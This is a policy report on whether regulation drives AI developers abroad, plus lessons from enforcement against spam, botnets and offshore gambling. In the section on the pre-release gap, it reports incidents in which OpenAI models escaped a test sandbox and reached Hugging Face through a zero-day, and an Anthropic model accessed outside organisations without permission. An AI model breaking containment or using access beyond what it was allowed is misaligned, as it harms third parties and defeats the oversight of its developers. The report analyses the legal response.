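Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and web browsing, became famous within days of its launch in March 2025. Its founders had built their company in China. After an American venture capital firm invested, they moved the headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, taking key engineers and dismissing most of the staff in China.

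The move made commercial sense because a Singapore company could raise money and buy services more easily. American rules restrict some investment in Chinese AI companies, and Manus relied on models from Anthropic, which doesn't offer them in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry then began examining whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 China's planning agency barred the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Manus was by then a Singaporean company being sold to an American one, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its technology came from China. This gave Beijing a legal argument and people it could pressure.

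Manus is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could do, because it built its product on other companies' models and so had no large data centres to leave behind. Even so, changing its registered address didn't put it beyond its former government's control.

### Withholding a product

A company can also stay where it is and withhold a product from one market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided AI launches in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

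Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, from the EU. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American launch. Meta used a licence to restrict access to Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025. Under that licence, people domiciled in the EU and companies based there have no rights to the models that handle images. The restriction does not apply to people who only use a product built on those models, so a French customer may use an American app that relies on Llama 4's image abilities.

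These examples are weak evidence about the effects of AI safety law. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals, and has since asked for its repeal. Meta complained mainly about data protection. Both companies were also bargaining, and could use the features missing in Europe to argue against the laws. Still, the delay did happen, and it hurt European users and developers.

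A regulator may also want a developer to withhold a product. Keeping an unsafe model off a country's market protects people there, at least until someone gets access to it through another country.

### The gap before release

A developer can't escape the EU AI Act's market test by moving its headquarters, but it can have a very capable model for months before selling access to anyone. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

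*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies still have opportunities for regulatory arbitrage despite the Act's reach abroad. An obvious one is the period before release, when a developer can use a model in-house, for example to write code or run experiments, without the public knowing. The developer doesn't have to move to a country with looser rules to do this.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that an unreleased or internal system can harm outsiders. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a flaw the software's maker didn't yet know about (a zero-day). In the other incident, a recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

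Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, a day before its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), retelling Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the AI Office then found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient. It sent them requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

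*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Some argue that the research exemption covers such tests.

The exclusion for work before release is hard to invoke if a model was already on sale in the EU, and the provider of one of the most capable models must then assess serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The company has a better case for the exclusion if the model was not yet on sale there. The Commission could reply that an agent inside another company's servers is plainly operating in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins.

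Once a company releases a model, the Commission could also ask how it handled the earlier stages of development. It could do so because the duties on the most capable models extend to risks that arise during development, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. This helps much less with a model that the company never releases.

No authority has settled the question. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, though Faisal reported that the decision might slip into January.

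Hacking laws apply inside laboratories too, but a conviction usually requires proof that someone knew about the break-in or intended it. When an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions, a prosecutor may find no such person, and the victim may do better to sue for negligence.

A law based on where the developer works can cover this period more directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. The drawback of such a law, as in the Getty case, is that a developer could, at least in principle, do the work somewhere else. Moving would not let it avoid a law that applies to models offered in Europe, unless it also gave up that market.

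### Regulation as a game

These choices fit the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe. The government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade or leave. If companies evade the law, the government can tolerate it or extend the law's reach, for instance to any conduct that affects people inside the country's borders.

This produces one of four results within a country: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues expect a company to comply when evasion would cost more than compliance, or when it fears tougher enforcement later. Partial evasion follows when a government lacks the skill or will to close loopholes. Their example of withdrawal is Google and Meta leaving China instead of accepting its censorship laws.

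Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs a company 10 and leaving costs it 100. Evading costs it 3 if the government does nothing and 30 if the government extends its reach. Evasion harms the government by 8, and extending its reach costs the government 5. The government will act, because 5 is less than 8, and a company that foresees this will comply. If another major power threatens trade retaliation and the cost of acting rises to 12, the government will do nothing, and the company will evade without leaving.

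The company would not leave in either version, since leaving costs far more than any of its other choices. But it may still gain by threatening to leave. The government may decide not to regulate if it believes that leaving would cost the company 5 instead of 100. A small number of actual relocations therefore doesn't prove that threats have no effect.

With many governments and companies playing at once, Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible outcomes for the world:

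| Outcome | How it comes about | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion so that each can keep its own rules | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
| Harmonisation | Conflicting rules become so costly that governments agree on common ones | Merger review, where one country can block a worldwide deal |
| One jurisdiction sets the standard | Companies apply the strictest rule everywhere because separate versions cost more | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
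| Full fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules at any price, and companies build separate products or leave | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

Lancieri and colleagues thought the Trump administration's first order on AI in January 2025, which cancelled several safety and transparency measures, might invite companies to shift operations to the United States. In the journal version of the argument, Lancieri expects some harmonisation among groups of countries with similar interests, despite a general pull towards isolation. Lancieri and colleagues worried most that companies would persuade governments everywhere to adopt weak rules, a different kind of harmonisation that would leave companies no need to move.

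### Do rules drive development away?

OpenAI made the industry's case in its April 2025 response to a British consultation on copyright, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. It argued that companies choose where to train models based on legal clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance, and that investment and talent will follow. The Getty case gives this some support, since the place of training changed which law applied.

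ITIF, an American technology policy institute, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that fines and compliance costs fall on the same companies that invest in frontier models, and that the Digital Markets Act gives Chinese platforms an unearned advantage. However, the EU has also placed ByteDance, a Chinese company, under that law's strictest duties. ITIF's complaint is that regulation makes companies poorer or slower where they are, rather than driving them abroad. Moving wouldn't help them, because the Digital Markets Act applies to any sufficiently large company that sells in Europe.

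*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that China, the supposed refuge from regulation, is stricter than it looks. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri also relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. An essay in Lawfare also rejects the idea that China races ahead without rules, but it puts more of the blame for Europe's gap on regulation. It treats Europe's near-absence from the AI frontier as a warning about over-regulation, and says scarce venture capital made the problem worse.

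Abiri also claims that good regulation can speed companies up. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, while approvals rose. Abiri concedes that bad rules do damage, citing American banking reforms that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and affected small banks most.

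This evidence is less direct than Abiri suggests, because none of it records an AI developer deciding where to work. An investor survey he cites on the value of clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Companies that finished the British financial tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may well have been stronger businesses to begin with. The drug example is the most useful because a drug company needs approval to sell in America, so it can't avoid American review by moving its laboratory. Abiri doesn't stress this point.

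The industry's warning that developers will move to escape regulation is so far unproven for safety rules. The recorded moves followed chip controls, investment restrictions and commercial opportunity. But few developers have yet faced an expensive safety law at home that they might move to escape. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were turning them into legal duties.

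### What holds a frontier developer in place

Individual researchers readily move between countries. Abiri cites a 2022 count in which 47% of leading AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many of them now work elsewhere. Moving a whole laboratory is harder, because hundreds of people would need visas, homes and a reason to go. A laboratory leaving San Francisco could also lose anyone who preferred to stay, since nearby rivals could hire them.

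The need for chips and power also makes it harder for a developer to move. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips in one place or a few connected ones, and the United States can restrict where those chips go. A small country with light regulation could host them only if the US government allowed it. It would also need a great deal of electricity, and a new power supply can take years to build. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can't move these buildings, but it can build the next one abroad. OpenAI, for example, has planned a very large site in Abu Dhabi. A few such decisions could shift much of a developer's computing abroad without anyone announcing that the company was leaving.

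When a law applies to sales, the location of a developer's customers does the most to keep the developer subject to it. A developer that moved from California to Singapore would still have to follow European and American market rules when selling in Europe and the United States.

These constraints on moving are weaker for developers that don't need to lead the field. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly spent about $6 million on computing for a training run that produced a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Abiri also reports that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A developer that accepts being some months behind needs fewer chips and can work in more places. If it gives its model away as open weights, it may also have no customers to lose.

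## What worked against spam and network attacks: laws, treaties, takedowns or payment blocks?

Twenty years before AI image services, spammers were sending mail to one country from computers in another and banking the money in a third. Governments and companies tried to stop them and other online offenders by passing a national law, signing a treaty, cutting off a host, and blocking payments. Researchers have measured the effects of all four.

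### A national law

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act allows spam, or unsolicited commercial email sent in bulk, under an opt-out rule. A business may email strangers until they ask it to stop, and then has ten business days to comply. An opt-in rule is stricter because it requires consent before the first message. The Act also requires honest subject lines, accurate routing information and a physical address. Government agencies and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't.

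The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, reviewed the results two years later in *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The report describes a test of 100 leading online retailers, all of which offered an opt-out and 89% of which honoured it. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites a count of ordinary spam that found much lower compliance, with only 14.3% of messages following the Act after six months and 5.7% after two years. Both counts can be right because they cover different senders. The Act changed what the retailers did, and they are elephants in Swire's sense, too large to hide, but most spam came from mice, the senders small enough to hide.

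The FTC also told Congress that spam volume had begun to level off and that less spam was reaching inboxes. It gave much of the credit to filters. By then, some internet providers were rejecting more than 80% of incoming email traffic before it entered their networks.

Kigerl tested the Act's effect on about 2.07 million spam messages, sent between 1998 and 2008 to bait addresses that existed only to attract spam. The Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. It also did not change the number of messages coming from American internet addresses, but this is weak evidence that spammers had not moved abroad. Most spam came from botnets, networks of hacked computers under one person's control, so the address on a message shows where the hacked computer is, which may not be where the spammer is.

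Prosecutions under the CAN-SPAM Act may have reduced spam more than passing the Act did. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) compared 5.5 million messages with monthly news reports of enforcement. Less spam tended to follow months with more trials and convictions, and months in which spammers spent more total days in detention. Fines had no measurable effect, which Kigerl attributed to spammers earning enough to pay them. Some spammers didn't have to pay in full. One group sued by the FTC agreed to a $230,000 judgment but owed only $20,000 because it couldn't afford the rest. The study's findings are correlations between monthly totals, so other events in the same months, such as a botnet losing its servers, could explain them.

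*Email spam origins* (2016) examined whether the Act had pushed spam out of the country. More trials and more press attention predicted less spam with American links, with the largest drop in the use of American domain names. Displacement is a plausible explanation, because a spammer can register the next domain abroad in minutes. But some American spammers may also have stopped, and a count of American-linked spam can't distinguish spam that moved abroad from spam that ended.

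The FTC acknowledged that it couldn't force a foreign domain registrar to say who was behind a website, and that it had trouble finding or recovering money in foreign accounts. Its report gives three examples of successful international cases, all with defendants based in the United States. In one case, the defendants had sent the proceeds to Latvia and used a Swedish contact address. In another, they ran a company registered in Cyprus, and the Cypriot government helped the FTC link them to it.

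### A treaty

The Convention on Cybercrime is meant to make that kind of help routine. The Council of Europe, a human rights and treaty body separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in 2001. Members agree to criminalize hacking and related acts in their own law and to help with each other's investigations, for instance by preserving computer data before someone deletes it. A state can join with reservations, which exempt it from particular duties.

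Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang tested in 2017 whether the convention deterred denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. They used records of attacks on computers in 106 countries, covering 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary of the study published by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, 23 of those countries had signed up, 12 of them with reservations.

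Hui and colleagues estimated that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. According to HKUST, the fall was as large as 68.7% in countries that had made no reservations, while countries with reservations saw no fall. A reservation on preserving stored data for other countries was associated with more attacks. Hui and colleagues took this as evidence that attackers worry about police forces working together.

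Attacks on countries outside the convention increased. The data count victims, so the displacement was in the choice of target. An attacker didn't have to move house, only to pick on people whose police had fewer foreign partners. (Bank deposits moved in a comparable way when some tax havens agreed to share information.)

Displacement also means that the headline difference between members and non-members overstates how much crime the convention prevented, which might be none. Suppose two countries have 100 attacks each. One joins the convention, and ten of its attacks shift to the other. The member now has 90 attacks, 18% fewer than the non-member's 110, but the total is still 200.

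The results are uncertain for other reasons too. Governments chose whether to join, and one that ratifies a cybercrime treaty may also be training its police and pressing companies to improve their security, which could also affect the number of attacks. The 68.7% figure is based on only 11 countries, those that had joined without reservations. The records cover only attacks that used random false return addresses, so they leave out other kinds of flooding.

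The difference between members with and without reservations is probably the most useful result, because both groups had decided to join. If it is correct, the duty to help other countries deterred attackers more than the shared definition of the crime did. A country can adopt a list of offences without becoming more willing to answer foreign police requests.

### Cutting off a host

Private companies can act against an offender in an afternoon, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify. Companies acted this quickly against McColo, a hosting company with servers in San José, California. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the spam-tracking organisation Spamhaus, reported that whoever controlled McColo was in Moscow. McColo's customers used its hosting for the control servers of six major botnets. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that those servers were behind more than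 75% of the world's daily spam.

Complaints to McColo achieved nothing for years. Then the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November 2008. American authorities had the right and the power to seize the servers, which were in the United States, but the network companies acted first. The case was therefore not strictly a coverage gap.

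Spam fell immediately after McColo was shut down. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries, although other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Much of that variation arose because people measured spam at different points. A company that counted only what got past its filters saw little change, because the filters had already been stopping most botnet spam. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some of those customers, the provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, and those rejections fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

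The hacked computers were still infected, though, and had only lost contact with the machines that controlled them. Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller to reconnect it for a few hours, and the botnets resumed sending. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some reduction in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but the number of known spam sources kept growing.

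Two weeks after the disconnection, several botnets had new control servers, according to eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*. Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, did not recover. Google's figures showed spam back at its old level by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, although an expert had told eWeek that this would not happen without Srizbi. Some of the control servers had moved to Russia, which had not joined the cybercrime convention. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less mail, to survive the next disconnection.

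The shutdown was worthwhile, even though its effect lasted only four months. If spam fell by 60% and then rose steadily back to its old level over that time, the shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of normal spam. It took the defenders very little effort, but they couldn't repeat it as easily once the control servers had moved to less cooperative hosts.

### Following the money

Every spam business needs several suppliers. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find which would be hardest to replace.

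Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly 969 million web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010, partly from anti-spam companies and partly from botnet software that they ran under controlled conditions. They used their own software to visit the sites and group pages that looked alike, then concentrated on three kinds of goods: drugs, replica luxury items and pirated software. Just 45 sales organisations, most of them "affiliate programs", were behind the sites that sold these goods. Affiliate programs design the shops, take the payments, arrange delivery and pay spammers a commission, usually 30% to 50%, on the sales they bring in.

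Levchenko and colleagues then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised, 56 led to an actual payment, and 49 led to a delivery. They chose only products such as herbal remedies and software they already had a licence for. Because the card issuer shared its records, they could see which bank had received the money.

They describe one purchase in detail:

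1. On 27 October the Grum botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra.
2. The link led to a Russian domain name, which someone had registered with a Russian company nine days earlier.
3. A server in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The affiliate program that owned the brand was based in Russia.
4. The checkout page came from an internet address in Turkey.
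5. The buyer's card issuer sent the money to Azerigazbank, a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan.
6. Ten days later an envelope arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

The sale of one packet of pills involved six foreign countries. Police in any of them could have removed part of the operation, but the importance of each part depends on how quickly the seller could replace it.

| | Domain name | Web server | Bank account for card payments |
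|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share in the 2010 data | Almost 40% (a Russian registrar) | Just over 10% (a Romanian host) | Over 60% (Azerigazbank) |
| Alternatives | About 900 accredited registrars | Thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers | Thousands of banks, few of them willing |
| Cost of a new one | Under $1 in bulk | From about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints | Set-up fees, plus money the old bank may keep |
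| Time to get a new one | Minutes | Almost none | At least five days, often weeks |

Counting suppliers is not enough to identify a good target, because spammers can replace some suppliers easily. One registrar handled almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer who loses that registrar can switch to another the same day.

A bank is harder to replace because it takes on a risk with each seller. The buyer's bank sends a card payment through a network such as Visa or MasterCard to the seller's bank, which has to cover any refunds buyers demand if the seller vanishes. The seller's bank therefore investigates new customers, charges risky ones more and holds back part of their income as security. In the 2010 data, three banks, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, received the payments for over 95% of the goods. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four more months, during which many sellers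 switched banks but only one new bank appeared.

The 95% is a share of the spam, and nobody knows the share of sales. The figure is also based on the assumption that every shop in an affiliate program used the same bank, although the test purchases showed only two exceptions.

A hypothetical example shows why the delay in opening a new payment account matters so much. Suppose a shop's account lasts 30 days before a complaint closes it, and a new one takes 10 days to open. The shop can then take payments 75% of the time. If complaints closed each account after 3 days, that would drop to 23%. But if reports took down each of the shop's domain names after one day, and a replacement took ten minutes, the site would still be online more than 99% of the time.

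Levchenko and colleagues proposed to use this delay. American banks would refuse certain card payments to any bank that test purchases had linked to spam, as US rules already required for some gambling payments. A few undercover purchases could update the list of these banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. Selling these goods may not have been a crime in the countries where the banks were, but American banks could refuse to pay even if nobody in Baku had broken Azerbaijani law. The buyers' country would be using its enforcement power at home, on its own banks.

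### When the brands complained

Something close to this began to happen in 2011. Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in June and raised its fines. Brand owners could buy a fake product, report the sale to the card network, and have the network press the seller's bank to close the account. Each purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured the effects. They tried to place 676 orders with 25 drug and 15 software programs over about two years, and 429 of them succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. Accounts that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. What the seller did next varied by trade:

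| Next order after an account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made drug sellers change banks but did not put more of them out of business. Sellers who changed banks could still lose the money their old bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. Complaints did much more damage to the trade in pirated software. One large manufacturer pursued every program it could find and complained again whenever a program opened a new account. In late November 2011, the operators of one program told their spammers that the bank had stopped working and that they were closing until they found another.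 Someone wrote on a Russian-speaking forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, users there reported that all such programs had closed.

The software figures rest on only 16 accounts. A Latvian bank that several programs used also collapsed that November for unrelated reasons, which must have added to their trouble. Some orders may have failed only because the seller recognised an undercover buyer. But the sellers' messages to their business partners are hard to dismiss, such as a drug spammer's complaint in March 2012 that Visa "is burning us with napalm".

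The sellers who survived adapted. Some kept accounts at several banks so that they could withstand losing one. Others telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their driving licence to weed out undercover buyers. These checks also scared away real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two programs that sold pirated software stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining. Because only a brand's owner could object to a fake, they kept their banks and went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Drug sellers increasingly disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and one seller of pirated software ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

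For example, complaints led one drug program, PharmCash, to lose its accounts at two banks, one in Mauritius and one in Georgia, and then to lose the replacement accounts at the same banks. It ended up with accounts at the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

WUSF (2016) reported that Damon McCoy had traced 97% of the money from sales of fake luxury goods to three big Chinese banks, including those two. After a complaint the bank would close the account, but the seller would often reappear with the same web address at the same bank. Visa could fine a bank between $5,000 and $200,000, but McCoy thought it couldn't push very hard, because the banks had a great deal of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market. By then McCoy (2016) was also describing middlemen who specialised in "bullet-proof" card processing for sellers of counterfeits.

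So pressuring an intermediary works only if the intermediary is hard to replace and would lose more by keeping the offender than by dropping them. A small bank in Baku would be in serious trouble if it lost access to Visa, but the Bank of China knows that Visa would hesitate to cut it off.

Another drawback of payment blocks is that no judge needs to approve them. In December 2010 Visa and MasterCard stopped payments to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything. Levchenko and colleagues expected a blacklist of banks to meet significant political resistance.

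### Cryptocurrency and free services

In 2012 cryptocurrency did not threaten payment blocks. McCoy and colleagues saw software sellers try Bitcoin after losing their card payments, apparently without success. More than 95% of one large online pharmacy's income had come through the card networks. Buyers had to know how to use an alternative to cards, and they could usually find another shop that took cards easily.

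Blocking card payments probably still deters some customers, though less than it did with spam, because cryptocurrency is now much easier to buy. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if a site doesn't accept cards, especially if that person is 15 and has no account at a cryptocurrency exchange. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand money, collect large sums in cryptocurrency, but their victims are desperate enough to learn how to use it. Payment blocks are weakest against fraud, where the scammer can coach the victim through every step of the transfer.

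Cryptocurrency also has intermediaries. Most people buy it with ordinary money at an exchange, which needs a bank and usually a licence. Companies that issue dollar-linked coins can freeze them. An authority can therefore press these companies to stop a seller from cashing out, as long as the exchange is in a country willing to act.

Free services are a bigger problem for payment blocks. Blocking payments to a spam pharmacy prevents the sale, but a nudification site can cause harm before anyone pays. Six of the ten large sites that Indicator's reporters tested showed a nude result for free. A payment block would have cut those sites' income without stopping that first image, which is enough to hurt the person in it. The block may still help over time, because free samples are usually meant to sell subscriptions and somebody has to pay for the computers. But images are cheap to make, and a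 site could turn to advertising.

Test purchases would also be harder to arrange for sites that make fake nudes. A software company could buy its own product and recognise a fake, and it had a legal claim and the money to complain every week. A woman shown in a fake nude has no staff to do this work. Someone acting for her would have to upload a photograph to prove what the site does, which could be a crime if the photograph showed a child.

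*Click Trajectories* supports targeting the supplier that is hardest to replace. That reasoning still applies, but the supplier may no longer be a bank. For a phone app it is the app store, because there are only two big ones. For a website built on a hosted model, it may be the model's developer. A website that runs its own copy of an open-weight model and charges nothing needs little more than a domain and a server, the two things spammers replaced most easily.

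## How far can one country's law reach offshore gambling sites?

Levchenko and colleagues had a model in American gambling law when they proposed that American banks refuse payments to spam sellers. Online gambling companies had set up in places such as Antigua, Gibraltar and Curaçao, obtained licences there, and taken bets from people in countries that banned them. Many used well-known brand names, so American authorities knew who they were.

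### The payment law of 2006

President George W. Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act on 13 October 2006. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payments for unlawful internet gambling, and required regulators to write rules for the firms that carry the payments. It relied on other federal and state laws to determine which gambling was unlawful.

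The Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury (2008) took two years after the Act to issue rules requiring American payment firms to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to stop the forbidden payments. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Introduction* to the rules, most financial institutions did not have to comply until June 2010.

Some gambling companies left long before that. PartyGaming, the owner of PartyPoker, had listed its shares in London in 2005 at a value of $8.46 billion, more than British Airways. It announced its exit from the United States before Bush had signed the bill. Every other publicly traded operator followed, according to Gambling and the Law, and the sector lost about $8 billion in stock market value in a day. These companies had good reason to be nervous, because in July 2006 American police had arrested the chief executive of BetOnSports, another London-listed company, while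 he was changing planes in Texas.

American casinos may have benefited from the Act. *Internet Gaming Regulation*, a study of share prices, linked it to an average rise of about 2.86% in the value of US-listed gaming companies.

Privately owned poker sites stayed and took over the customers. One of them, Absolute Poker, announced three days after the signing that Congress had "no control over" its payment transactions. *The Online Poker Database of the University of Hamburg* (Fiedler, 2012) reports that in May 2010 PokerStars had 40% of worldwide traffic, Full Tilt Poker 20% and PartyPoker only 6%. The United States was still the largest market, with about 1.43 million players. Fiedler also compared 15 countries and found that a legal ban had no significant effect on how many people played. He took this to mean that governments weren't enforcing their bans. The sample is small, but the American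 figures are consistent with his finding.

In its first four and a half years, the Act mainly moved players from companies with public accounts to companies willing to ignore it.

### The 2011 indictments

The remaining sites had trouble getting paid, because American banks and card issuers mostly refused to handle their money. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the sites allegedly got around this by using middlemen, who invented hundreds of online shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls and told the banks that poker deposits were purchases from these shops.

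Banks kept finding and closing the accounts. By late 2009, prosecutors alleged, PokerStars and Full Tilt were looking for banks that would knowingly take the money. One middleman and an associate agreed to invest $10 million in SunFirst, a small bank in Utah, for a stake of more than 30%. The bank's vice chairman allegedly also asked for a $20,000 "bonus". A poker site that wanted steady deposits from Americans was vulnerable because it needed access to American banks, whereas spammers had needed only a willing bank in Azerbaijan.

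On 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday, US prosecutors announced charges against 11 people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. The prosecutors also seized five domain names, obtained a court order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and sought at least $3 billion in penalties and forfeited money. Eight of the 11 people charged were outside the United States, and police arrested only two that day, in Utah and Nevada.

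An American company runs the .com registry, so prosecutors could seize the sites' addresses. They could also bring fraud charges over the alleged lies to American banks, and those charges did not depend on whether poker counts as gambling. All the major sites stopped serving Americans. In 2012 PokerStars settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to forfeit $547 million to the United States and to take over Full Tilt.

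Players were also hurt. Five days after the seizures, prosecutors let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their domains again so they could return Americans' deposits. Full Tilt couldn't return the deposits because it had not kept customers' money in separate accounts. The government later used settlement money to repay Full Tilt's American customers.

### How much gambling stopped

Two economists in Hamburg had recorded poker traffic before the indictments and did so again in 2013. Fiedler and Wilcke, in *Der Markt für Onlinepoker 2013*, estimated the number of active players and the fees that they paid to the sites:

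| | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active American players | 1,429,943 | 87,309 | −94% |
| Fees from American players | $973 million | $31 million | −97% |
| Fees from players elsewhere | $2,638 million | $2,181 million | −17% |

The fall is too large to be explained by a general loss of interest in poker. The 2013 estimate for Americans is uncertain because it depends mainly on one network that still accepted them, Lock Poker. But even if the true figure were three times as high, the American market would still have shrunk by about 90%.

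Poker was unusually easy to disrupt, though. People choose a poker site partly because other people are playing there, so a site that loses most of its players becomes less attractive to the rest. Fiedler and Wilcke think this effect also reduced play in other countries. Online casinos and nudification services don't depend on having many users in this way. The poker data also can't show whether Americans who gave up poker began betting on sports or playing slot machines at other offshore sites.

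Some players moved to smaller operators. GosuGamers, a gaming news site, reported that traffic rose by almost 25% at Bodog and 23% at the Merge network soon after the seizures, while Full Tilt's fell by nearly half. Neither had been among the ten largest in Fiedler's 2010 list, so these gains replaced only a small part of the traffic the big sites had lost. The replacements could also be worse for customers. Lock Poker, for example, closed in 2015 without paying many of its players.

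Licensed online gambling sites opened in Nevada, New Jersey and Delaware in 2013. Regulators initially refused PokerStars because, unlike PartyPoker, it had kept serving Americans after 2006. Amaya, a Canadian casino supplier, bought PokerStars for $4.9 billion in 2014, and the brand entered New Jersey two years later.

### The return of offshore sites

Sustaining the success of 2011 required continued enforcement, which didn't happen. In a letter to the Justice Department, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) complained that federal action against offshore gambling sites had been "extremely limited" since 2013. The state attorneys general who signed the letter asked for domain seizures and payment blocks, the same measures that had worked against poker sites. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) replied by listing its legal powers but didn't promise to bring any particular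 case.

The attorneys general put illegal online gambling at more than $400 billion a year, but that estimate comes from the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos and benefits when governments pursue their competitors. The estimate also counts money wagered, not money lost, so a gambler who bets the same $10 ten times adds $100 to the total but may have lost very little.

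States have meanwhile acted alone. The Michigan Gaming Control Board (2026) ordered 45 offshore operators to stop within a four-month period. In 2025 the Louisiana Gaming Control Board (2025) sent an order to the company behind Bovada, a large site based in Curaçao, followed by more than 40 letters to other operators. InGame, a trade publication, reported that Bovada had added many states to the list of places it won't serve. Bovada may have feared a federal case if it ignored the states, or decided that a few states weren't worth the trouble. Either way, it could keep operating in the other states.

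Federal prosecutors still bring cases when they can reach the operator. In June 2026 they announced the prosecution of a California man who admitted running an unlicensed sportsbook from Costa Rica and hiding $4.2 million of income, according to Hello Rookie's *DOJ Fraud Division Prosecutes Illegal Offshore Sportsbook Operator* (2026).

### Antigua's complaint

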